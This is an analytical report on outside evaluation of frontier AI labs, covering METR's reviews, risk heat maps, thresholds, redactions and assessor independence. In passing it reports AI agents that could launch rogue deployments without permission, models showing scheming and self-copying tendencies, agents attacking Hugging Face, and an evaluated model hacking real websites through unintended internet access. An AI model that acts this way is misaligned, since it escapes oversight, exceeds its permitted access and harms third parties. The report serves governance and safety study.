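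In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. METR's reviews support her view. In 2025 it complained that Anthropic had not said how complex a "complex" task was, and in March 2026 it wanted more testable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Asking for precision can help, though, and Anthropic did clarify some of its claims after METR objected. Reviews may be useful for now mainly because they force a company to state its argument clearly enough for others to challenge it.

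### The Frontier Risk Report

In these reviews, Anthropic decided which argument METR would examine, but METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

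Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

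METR organised its evidence much as a detective would:

- *Means* covers the harmful actions that agents are able to take.
- *Motive* is about whether they might attempt such actions.
- *Opportunity* is about whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

A rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity. This division helps an assessor combine different kinds of work. Capability tests mostly provide evidence about means, tests of the model's tendencies provide evidence about motive, and a review of the company's practices provides evidence about opportunity.

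METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust. It expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR also published a frank list of the pilot's weaknesses. One was that any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR named four participants, but readers can't know whether a fifth started and then withdrew, perhaps because its results were embarrassing. METR allowed silent exits partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

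The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR objected only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported the main findings were removed without a note. A statement that nothing important is missing therefore depends on METR's judgment of what is important.

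METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says that its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions, so a reader can't tell which claims it omitted out of ordinary caution and which out of tact. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and uses a significant number of free tokens from them. The lack of comparisons also makes the report much less useful to somebody deciding which company to trust.

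METR had more freedom over what it published than in its reviews of Anthropic's reports from the same months, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR notified them by sending a near-final draft a week before publication, and made minor edits after reading their comments.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the weaknesses it lists give little reason to think that it exaggerated the danger. Unannounced withdrawals by companies, redactions and tactful wording would all tend to make the companies look safer, so including the missing information would more likely have made the findings more worrying than less. Even without it, METR reported that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started operating without permission.

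## How findings become risk categories, thresholds and heat maps

After an assessor delivers its findings, the developer's staff have to decide what to do about them. Large companies often keep a *risk register*, which lists the dangers they track, with a rating and a responsible person for each. An executive may read only the entry that was changed in response to the findings, and not the assessor's full report, which can run to a hundred pages.

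In a hypothetical audit, an assessor gives a coding agent 200 tasks, and in three of them the agent copies passwords it doesn't need. Staff have to choose which risk on the register this finding belongs to, rate that risk, and check whether the result takes the model past a threshold. The finding can lose much of its meaning during these steps, even if everyone involved is honest.

### Choosing the list of risks

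Risk taxonomies differ in how they sort risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how risky they are, while some frontier developers sort dangers by what a model can do. The table compares three taxonomies that an assessor might come across.

| List | Main divisions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Deliberate misuse; unintended behaviour; information security; emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI | Deciding what an auditor should examine at a developer |
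| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Naming the risks that developers who sign must always assess for their most capable models |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious use; human–computer interaction; social, economic and environmental harm; failures of the AI system itself | Collecting and sorting the risks that other people have described |

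Developers can sign the EU Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its list of risks is short enough that a company could commission an assessment for each one. The MIT repository is a research database whose first version, in 2024, gathered more than 700 risks from 43 earlier lists. Its compilers also sorted the risks by cause: whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. A company could use the database to find risks missing from its own list, though it couldn't hire an assessor for each of the 700.

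The agent's copying of passwords would probably go under unintended behaviour in Brundage's scheme. A company using the EU list could file it under cyberattacks or loss of control, and that choice would affect which test it commissions next. It might test whether criminals could use the agent to break into networks if it chose cyberattacks, or how often the agent exceeds its instructions if it chose loss of control. The second test is much closer to what the assessor saw.

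A risk that isn't on the list is in a worse position. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts methods from other industries, proposes that each risk have a *risk owner*, the person responsible for managing it. An owner has a reason to hire outsiders to test it. If a risk has no owner, probably nobody will order a test, and the lack of results can then make the risk seem unimportant.

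Some lists of AI risks include persuasion and others leave it out. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and said it would address it through usage rules and other measures. Three months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed most of the models it covered in a warning zone for persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI may have had good reasons to handle persuasion elsewhere, but anyone who read only its list of severe risks would not have seen persuasion mentioned.

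Anthropic's August 2026 report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz calls it odd that hacking is not among these core dangers. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks the company needs to deal with hacking in practice.

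According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". That category makes sense for attacks a model carries out on its own initiative. If a criminal used an obedient model to carry out the same attack, it would not count as misalignment, and the company would need another category for it.

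*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends *open-ended red teaming*, in which experts search for risk factors that the company initially missed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of criteria for grading developers' safety policies, calls for details of the time, resources, access and expertise that such a team gets. If the team finds a new kind of danger or a new route to a familiar one, the company should revise its analysis. An assessor can do this kind of search only if the contract sets aside time for it.

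### Scoring likelihood and severity

OpenAI says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it rates each identified risk by its likelihood and its potential impact on users, the public and OpenAI. Staff then compare the result with set limits and class the risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable.

OpenAI's ratings count harm to the company as well as harm to the public. This is normal in corporate risk management, but it can make a rating hard for outsiders to interpret, because a fault that embarrasses the company could rank as high as one that endangers the public. OpenAI also acknowledges that some harms are hard to quantify, so it relies on expert judgement, and that it may need to recheck its scores as models change.

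Companies often display such ratings in a *risk matrix*, the usual form of risk heat map. Likelihood runs along one side and severity along the other, and the colour of each cell shows how urgently to act. Many users number the bands on each side and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that organisations used risk matrices in areas as different as terrorism and road building, although there was little research on whether they improved decisions.

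The score is a rough substitute for *expected loss*, which is probability times severity. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000. Anthropic's August report breaks risk down similarly, with one more factor. Mowshowitz describes the formula as the probability that a problem occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. He agrees with it but doesn't know how anyone would measure the quantities in it. Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low", which avoids false precision but leaves readers to guess what the words mean.

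A grid can put two risks in the wrong order. In a simple example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a severity of 1 meaning the worst possible loss, and cutoffs at one third and two thirds divide each scale into three bands.

| | Probability | Severity | Grid score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.116 |
| Risk B | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.304 |

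A company using this grid would deal with A before B, although B's expected loss is about 2.6 times as large. A is just above the lower cutoff on both scales, while B is just below it on probability. If B's probability were 0.34 instead of 0.32, its score would double to 6, but its expected loss would grow by only about 6%.

Risks with the same score can also have very different expected losses. A risk with probability and severity both equal to 0.66 would score 4, as A does, but its expected loss would be 0.436, nearly four times A's. Cox calls this problem *range compression*.

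### Cox's critique and the replies to it

Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more likely hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can do worse than random choice. This pattern is common because people usually work hard to prevent severe harms that happen often, so most of the severe harms that remain are rare.

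*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains Cox's work on when a grid's colours rank risks in agreement with the underlying numbers. Cox started from a few modest requirements. For example, every risk in a red cell should have a higher expected loss than every risk in a green one, and a small increase in probability and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red.

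On a 3-by-3 grid with ordinary scales, these requirements mean that every cell in the lowest probability or lowest severity band must be green, because each of those cells includes some trivial risks, whose probability or severity is almost zero. Risk B is in the lowest probability band, so it is green even in a colouring that meets Cox's requirements. Risk A is in the middle cell, which is yellow.

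This is especially awkward for frontier AI, where assessors worry most about rare catastrophes. A 30% chance of catastrophe and a 0.01% chance would both be in the same green cell. Finer bands help, particularly if each step represents a tenfold increase. Users should then add the two band numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding exponents of ten multiplies the underlying quantities. If two risks' totals differ by one, their order can still be wrong, but only when the risks differ by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by two or more, the order is right, provided the estimates put both risks in the correct bands.

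Defenders of risk matrices reply that people rarely use a grid on its own. Staff filling one in together have to explain their assumptions, and the discussion may be more useful than the final rating. A grid also keeps a workshop moving and gives managers a quick picture of complicated information. The defenders accept Cox's mathematics but argue that it doesn't account for users' knowledge or their ability to fix poor definitions.

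That defence is fair for a grid that a team uses in a meeting, but weaker for one that a company publishes, because the public did not hear the discussion. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) restates many of the objections and argues for using ranges and probability distributions throughout. Ordinal scales rank risks without measuring the distance between them, so a "3" is worse than a "2" by an unknown amount. Nobody has reliable probabilities for AI catastrophes, and a single precise figure could mislead people more than a colour does, but a wide range would at least show readers how uncertain the company is.

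The invented agent copied passwords in 1.5% of runs, but 200 runs are a small sample. If the runs were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.3% to 4.3%. Staff would also have to decide which event they were rating. Over a million tasks, the agent would almost certainly copy somebody's password, yet the chance that this leads to a disaster might be tiny. One employee could reasonably enter "almost certain, minor" and another "rare, catastrophic". Cox warns that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, so an assessor should state exactly which event a likelihood rating refers to.

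### Colours that tell people what to do

In its July 2025 study, Shanghai AI Laboratory covered seven areas of risk and set two lines in each, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled use, and the red zone means suspending development or use.

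None of the models crossed a red line, or the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most stayed in the green zone for copying themselves and for deception and scheming, but several reasoning models entered the yellow zone in both areas. For biological and chemical dangers, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

These colours are easier to use than a score of 4 because each has a consequence that readers can check for. If a company put a model in the yellow zone and did not strengthen its safeguards, an outsider could point this out. The researchers also reported their doubt about biology, which a coloured cell alone would not have shown.

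The green ratings were for particular models in mid-2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were newer and different, so the attack doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. But anyone who still thought of hacking as a "green" risk would have been badly out of date.

The research group Concordia AI worked with the laboratory on the framework behind these zones. In November 2026 it published another with Z.AI, a Chinese developer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose files anyone can download. A developer can take a hosted model offline if its rating gets worse, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Before releasing a downloadable model, a company therefore has to consider what somebody might later do to it, including retraining it or removing its safeguards.

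### Coverage maps and untested cells

Another kind of heat map, a *coverage map*, shows how thoroughly evaluators have tested for each risk. Dark green might mean a long assessment with good access, pale green a brief test, and grey no test. The colours don't measure how dangerous the model is, so its worst problem could be dark green and a minor one grey.

OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 make a simple example, using the risk categories from Brundage and colleagues.

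| Risk category | What the four agreements cover | Colour on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | Parts of training, tests and internal use | Pale green |
| Deliberate misuse | Very little in this phase | Grey, or very pale green |
| Information security | Not a stated subject | Grey |
| Emergent social phenomena | Not a stated subject | Grey |

The map covers the agreements, not everything OpenAI does. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute has tested the company's safeguards against misuse by attacking them. A map of all outside work would therefore show more colour, and readers need to know which kind of map they have.

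Copying a grey, untested cell onto a risk heat map as green is a serious mistake. Staff can do this by accident if the software has no colour for "unknown", or if they read "no findings" as "no problem". Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and they have a test that would detect the ability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. Without a test it stays at 20%, so colouring both cells green would hide a fourfold difference in risk.

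A heat map should show a result from a weak test in a paler colour. If the test would detect an ability only 30% of the time, a pass would lower the chance that the model has the ability only from 20% to about 15%. An assessor who reports a pass should therefore say how likely the test was to detect the ability.

When Anthropic rated the danger from known chemical and biological weapons in February 2026, it assumed that its bioweapon filters were on everywhere. Nobody had checked, and the company had overlooked its contractor platforms, so it in effect coloured an untested heat-map cell green. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written for security specialists, the gap in the filters lasted eleven months.

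Mowshowitz also describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the company's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A map based on the evaluation's design would have shown a closed test environment. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both mistakes, but they show why a coverage map should distinguish between safeguards that have been tested and those that have only been documented.

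### When a model is close to a threshold

A threshold is meant to commit a company in advance to act on certain results, which publishing a rating does not do by itself. Under the policy OpenAI described in 2025, a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before the company develops it further. Executives will find it harder to explain away a bad result if they have publicly made such a commitment.

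Thresholds have the drawback of reducing a measurement to a yes or no. A model just below the threshold gets the same answer as one far below it, even if the measurement is too rough to tell whether the first model is really below the threshold.

METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report is a good example. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the definition in the company's July 2026 policy as two conditions:

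- Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI doing the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

If Anthropic doubled its rate of progress simply by buying far more chips, it would not meet the second condition.

In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one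 leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was correct about that indicator, since a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined a larger gap than 1.5%. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That wording would also have been accurate, and readers would have learned from it that the company might already have reached its own warning line.

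METR could accept that the mid-July models posed a low risk and still think it plausible that these models had crossed the early warning threshold, because a warning should come before the danger. A heat map could therefore show the risk in green, with a separate mark to show that the models might have crossed the warning threshold.

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's reading. Its best estimate was below the threshold, it believed the true value was probably lower still, and a single indicator is weak evidence about a company's entire research effort. A company that treated every plausible crossing as real might respond to so many false alarms that its staff stopped taking alarms seriously.

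Whether this case succeeds depends on what the warning is for. If the company can only respond or not respond, it should respond when the probability of a crossing is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from responding to a false alarm and *M* is the harm from missing a real one. If missing a real warning would do nine times as much harm as responding to a false one, the company should respond at any probability above 10%. An early warning usually leads to closer study and stronger precautions, and taking these steps unnecessarily is much less harmful than being unprepared. METR's word "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, but a finding of "plausible" would often be enough to justify these steps.

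By early November, Anthropic itself was using stronger language, saying in the document it filed before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's investigation, concluded from METR's published assessment of the company's acceleration that Anthropic had already crossed it. That assessment covered progress up to October, so she could be right even if Anthropic was still below the threshold in July.

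Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the February report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the new wording of the research threshold harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the threshold for new biological weapons, which now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, not other ways it might help.

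He also expects any frontier developer to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks companies should need much better reasons to change a threshold when a model is about to cross it than at other times. But he accepts some revisions, because a company that could never relax a rule would be reluctant to make strict ones. An assessor can help by naming the version of the threshold it used and, where possible, saying whether its conclusion would differ under the old one.

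### What an entry needs besides a colour

In August 2026, a reader could have reduced Anthropic's section on automated research to a single green cell marked "low". The table shows what else the entry could include after METR's review.

| Part of the entry | Automated research at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Rating | Low risk of catastrophe; METR agrees |
| Threshold | Anthropic: not yet a factor of 2. METR: plausibly crossed |
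| Estimate | 1.97 on one private indicator, as Brinsa reports; no range for July |
| Date | Models of 15 July; review published on 5 November |
| Access | Private report, a large amount of other non-public data, and interviews |
| Untested | METR did not try the unreleased models itself |

A missing range is worth recording because 1.97 looks more precise than it is. METR's separate assessment, for October, gave about 2 as the most likely figure, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. An entry with that range would make it obvious that comparing 1.97 with 2 could not settle the matter.

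The date matters because estimates can change quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included newer internal models. The entry needs the date of the evidence as well as the date of publication, because METR's review came out nearly four months after the day it describes, and a company can train and start using a new model in that time. If findings have expiry conditions, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend, the cell could turn grey when the company replaces the model.

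Reviewers' access can differ between sections of the same report. For the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had far more information for the section on automated research. If a heat map labeled both sections' cells "reviewed by METR", a reader would not know that one review was much deeper.

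The entry should also show the level of danger separately from the strength of the evidence. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence for it. A company could show this with a pale green cell, or with a green cell and a warning beside it. If it combines the two in one rating, readers can't tell why the rating has changed. This seems to have happened with the misalignment rating in August. Axios reports that Anthropic cited cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating to "low", but in the argument that Mowshowitz examines, Anthropic says its claims imply a "very low" risk and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Both explanations may be true, but a company needs better safeguards if it has found more danger and better tests if it has become less certain.

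## What gets published and what is withheld

When a developer reads an assessor's draft, it can often change what the public later gets to read. The contract limits how much.

### From the private draft to the public text

The company first corrects factual errors. For example, an assessor might write that a monitoring system covers 60% of the company's AI agents when the true figure is 80%, because the assessor used an old list. If the company shows this, the assessor should correct the number. If the company wants the monitoring called "developing" instead of "weak", it is asking for a different judgement, and the assessor should refuse unless the company offers new evidence.

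The company then asks for redactions. The assessor can accept them, dispute them, or suggest vaguer wording that keeps the point. If the contract allows it, the assessor tells readers that something is missing and whether it mattered.

An evaluator can tell readers what it withheld in very few words. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, answered a question online by listing what METR had removed: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. None of it had affected METR's conclusions.

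Readers get no such notice about material that was never in the draft. When Anthropic wrote about automated research in February 2026, it gave METR a separate non-public document with some of the evidence behind its claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says this included some results of the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. Assessors also withhold material. Cotra says METR published an appendix on its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code.

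### Approving, redacting and delaying

A contract can give the developer three different powers over a report, and a company that gives up one may keep the others.

| Power | What the developer can do | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Stop the whole report | Nothing, and perhaps no sign that a report existed |
| Redaction | Remove particular information | The report with gaps, which the assessor may or may not be free to point out |
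| Delay | Postpone publication | The report, possibly after the decision it could have influenced |

In October 2026, Anthropic gave up the right to approve METR's reports but kept the right to redact them, which it described as narrow. According to METR's account of its November assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Nearly everything METR learned inside the company was non-public, so Anthropic could have removed almost all the evidence while leaving the conclusions intact.

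Anthropic had the same right to redact both reports that METR published on 5 November, but the effects were very different. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR could describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions. In its assessment of how fast AI was speeding up research, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

If a company can delay publication with no fixed limit, it has something close to a veto. A contract can prevent this by setting a maximum delay, after which the assessor may publish even if the company hasn't finished its repairs. A company may also be able to stop publication by leaving the project. Participants in METR's four-company pilot could do this silently.

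Sometimes the developer can edit the evaluator's text. For the September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic was able to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's own document about the model. Because METR could refuse to sign off on a summary it disagreed with, it had more control than if Anthropic had written the findings. But readers can't tell which phrases came from METR and which from Anthropic. METR handles this fairly by describing the arrangement at the top of its page.

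### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's November assessment is the best example so far of good access combined with heavy redaction. According to METR's figures, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, just over eleven weeks. That is roughly six person-months, about a quarter of the staff time Apollo Research plans to put in at OpenAI. The work began nine weeks before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, so METR had more time than the date of the announcement suggests.

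METR's team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says it also saw forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

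METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that the company's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at around double the earlier pace. METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR gave several figures, which measure different things.

| Figure | What it describes |
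|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% confidence interval for that growth |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The spread of estimates when METR analysed the index in other reasonable ways |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR included models from all developers |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

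The drop to 1.4 is the figure that fits the main conclusion least well. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was and weaken the main estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure that includes those competitors could be misleading and the main estimate would mostly hold.

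METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, was due to AI, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company now makes two years of progress at the old pace in one year. On the simplest reading, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year, and other causes, such as new staff, for the remaining 0.2. At 1.3 times the old pace, AI would account for about 0.24 of a year, and at 3 times, about 1.6 years. Those two estimates differ almost sevenfold, even before allowing for doubt about the 80%.

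Not everyone at METR necessarily agreed on the headline figure. Brinsa attributes it to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment.

News coverage left out some of these qualifications. AP (2026) opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is close to METR's finding, but METR's comparison spanned about a year and a half and covered only well-specified tasks. Redaction makes such simplifications harder to correct, because readers who check the original report still can't see much of the evidence.

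### What a reader can and cannot check

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can learn roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it showed.

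Readers can check the estimate of Anthropic's pace only in part. Anyone can compare the benchmark scores of released models, but Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at those could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for sustained acceleration depends on newer, unreleased models, and outsiders can't rerun the tests on those.

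The causes of the acceleration are even harder to check. Lorica reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it. To test this, an outsider would need to know how much compute Anthropic had used for each model, but Anthropic lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive. The guess of 80% also draws on interviews and records of internal AI use that readers can't examine.

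METR's view of the coming year is the hardest to check. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further. This matters for deciding how urgently to regulate, because a doubling that soon levels off is much less alarming than one that continues. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so an outside expert who suspects that METR overlooked one can't check whether it did.

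Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have found the same evidence more or less worrying, so the redacted material might not settle the matter even if it were published.

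In September, Cotra wrote that outsiders must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but should see enough evidence to form their own views on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepted that companies would need some redactions to protect intellectual property. But the November report could not meet her standard, because such redactions covered much of the evidence on which readers would most want to test METR's judgement.

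### Anthropic's reason and its letter to Parliament

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a stronger argument than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy, because faster AI research is the danger METR was investigating. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research twice as fast, publishing them could help its competitors do the same.

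The redactions also don't seem to have protected Anthropic from an embarrassing conclusion, because METR published a worrying one and the company broadly agrees with it. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might not have given METR access at all. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report, and he credits the company for allowing the investigation.

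Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument support the same redactions. A fact that would help a rival catch up is both dangerous to publish and commercially valuable to keep secret, so outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. A company could use the same safety argument to withhold almost anything about how it trains its models.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The company would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's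 work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He said he understood the commercial concern and that it was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for the report on that basis by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

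Byrne's argument is stronger in this exchange. White explained why rivals should not read the material, but gave no separate reason for withholding it from legislators who would keep it secret. There may be such a reason, since politicians and their staff can leak, and a company that shows its secrets to one parliament will probably get requests from others. Anthropic would need to argue that these risks outweigh the benefit of letting someone outside the company and METR read the material.

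### Ways to make withheld evidence more useful

A developer could agree in advance to give the full report to its board or to a public authority. OpenAI has agreed to give its board Transluce's unredacted findings. Directors can order changes, and giving them the report exposes few secrets. But they are responsible for the company's success as well as its safety, so the public could infer very little from their silence.

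A public authority has less reason to protect the company, but it needs a right to the report. Anthropic could turn down the committee's first request because it wasn't legally binding. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had also declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require it to hand over information.

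METR has suggested sharing sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries when full publication would be unwise. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR also warned that disclosure could leak competitive information or give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. A rule that covered only existing reports could strengthen that incentive, since a company could escape the rule by never commissioning a report. Officials would also need experts to help them understand the material. Legislators who received the full November report, for example, would have to interpret evidence that both METR and Anthropic found ambiguous.

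A second assessor with the same access could address this ambiguity more directly. It should record its own estimate before seeing METR's, so that it isn't influenced by the published figure. If it also arrived at about 2, readers would have more reason to trust METR's judgement, whereas if it arrived at 1.4, they would learn that competent people disagree about the same evidence, without either team revealing a secret. The second team wouldn't need to repeat all eleven weeks of work, because it could start with the records METR had found most informative.

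METR has broader access than any of Anthropic's other assessors. Even a second assessor with the same access would add little if it shared METR's assumptions, which could easily happen in such a small field.

*Time-limited redactions* suit the reason Anthropic gave, because information that would speed up a competitor today should be much less useful once competitors have caught up, which may not take long at the pace METR estimates. A contract could require the company to release each redacted passage after a year unless it gives a new reason not to. Some facts would need to stay redacted for longer, such as a security weakness that the company still hasn't fixed. The release would come too late to influence decisions about the models in the report, but after a few years outsiders could compare METR's interpretation with what had happened since and see how well it had judged evidence that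 they couldn't see at the time.

The easiest remedy is a *redaction statement* that explains how each removal affects the conclusions. METR's table comes close. A fuller version would list, for each missing item, the conclusion it supports and whether that conclusion would be weaker or different without it. For example, an assessor might write that the company removed figures on staff output, and that without them the estimate of AI's contribution would be the same but less certain.

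Even this can reveal too much. If METR wrote that figures on computing power had raised its estimate, a competitor might work out something about Anthropic's training. An assessor could more safely publish two estimates, one based on public evidence alone and one on everything it saw, without explaining the difference. METR did something similar without numbers in its May review, when it said how it would probably have judged Anthropic's conclusion from the company's report alone. Two estimates in the November assessment would have shown readers how much of the "around twice" figure depended on evidence that Anthropic withheld.

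## Who pays the assessor and how independent it is

When a company withholds much of the evidence, readers have to trust the assessor's judgement, so it matters who pays the assessor and what else it wants from the company. Anthropic pays one of its assessors, Accenture, and gives another, METR, free use of its models. Neither could do the work without Anthropic's invitation.

### How payment can affect a finding

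An assessor paid by the company it assesses has a financial reason not to upset it. Suppose the assessor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects the work to last five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is about $300,000. If a softened report has only a 5% chance of being discovered, softening it is profitable unless being caught would cost the assessor at least $6 million.

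Few assessors would do this calculation, let alone falsify a result. But an assessment involves many judgement calls, such as whether an odd transcript shows scheming or a software bug. An assessor who hopes to keep a client may decide several of them in the client's favour without noticing.

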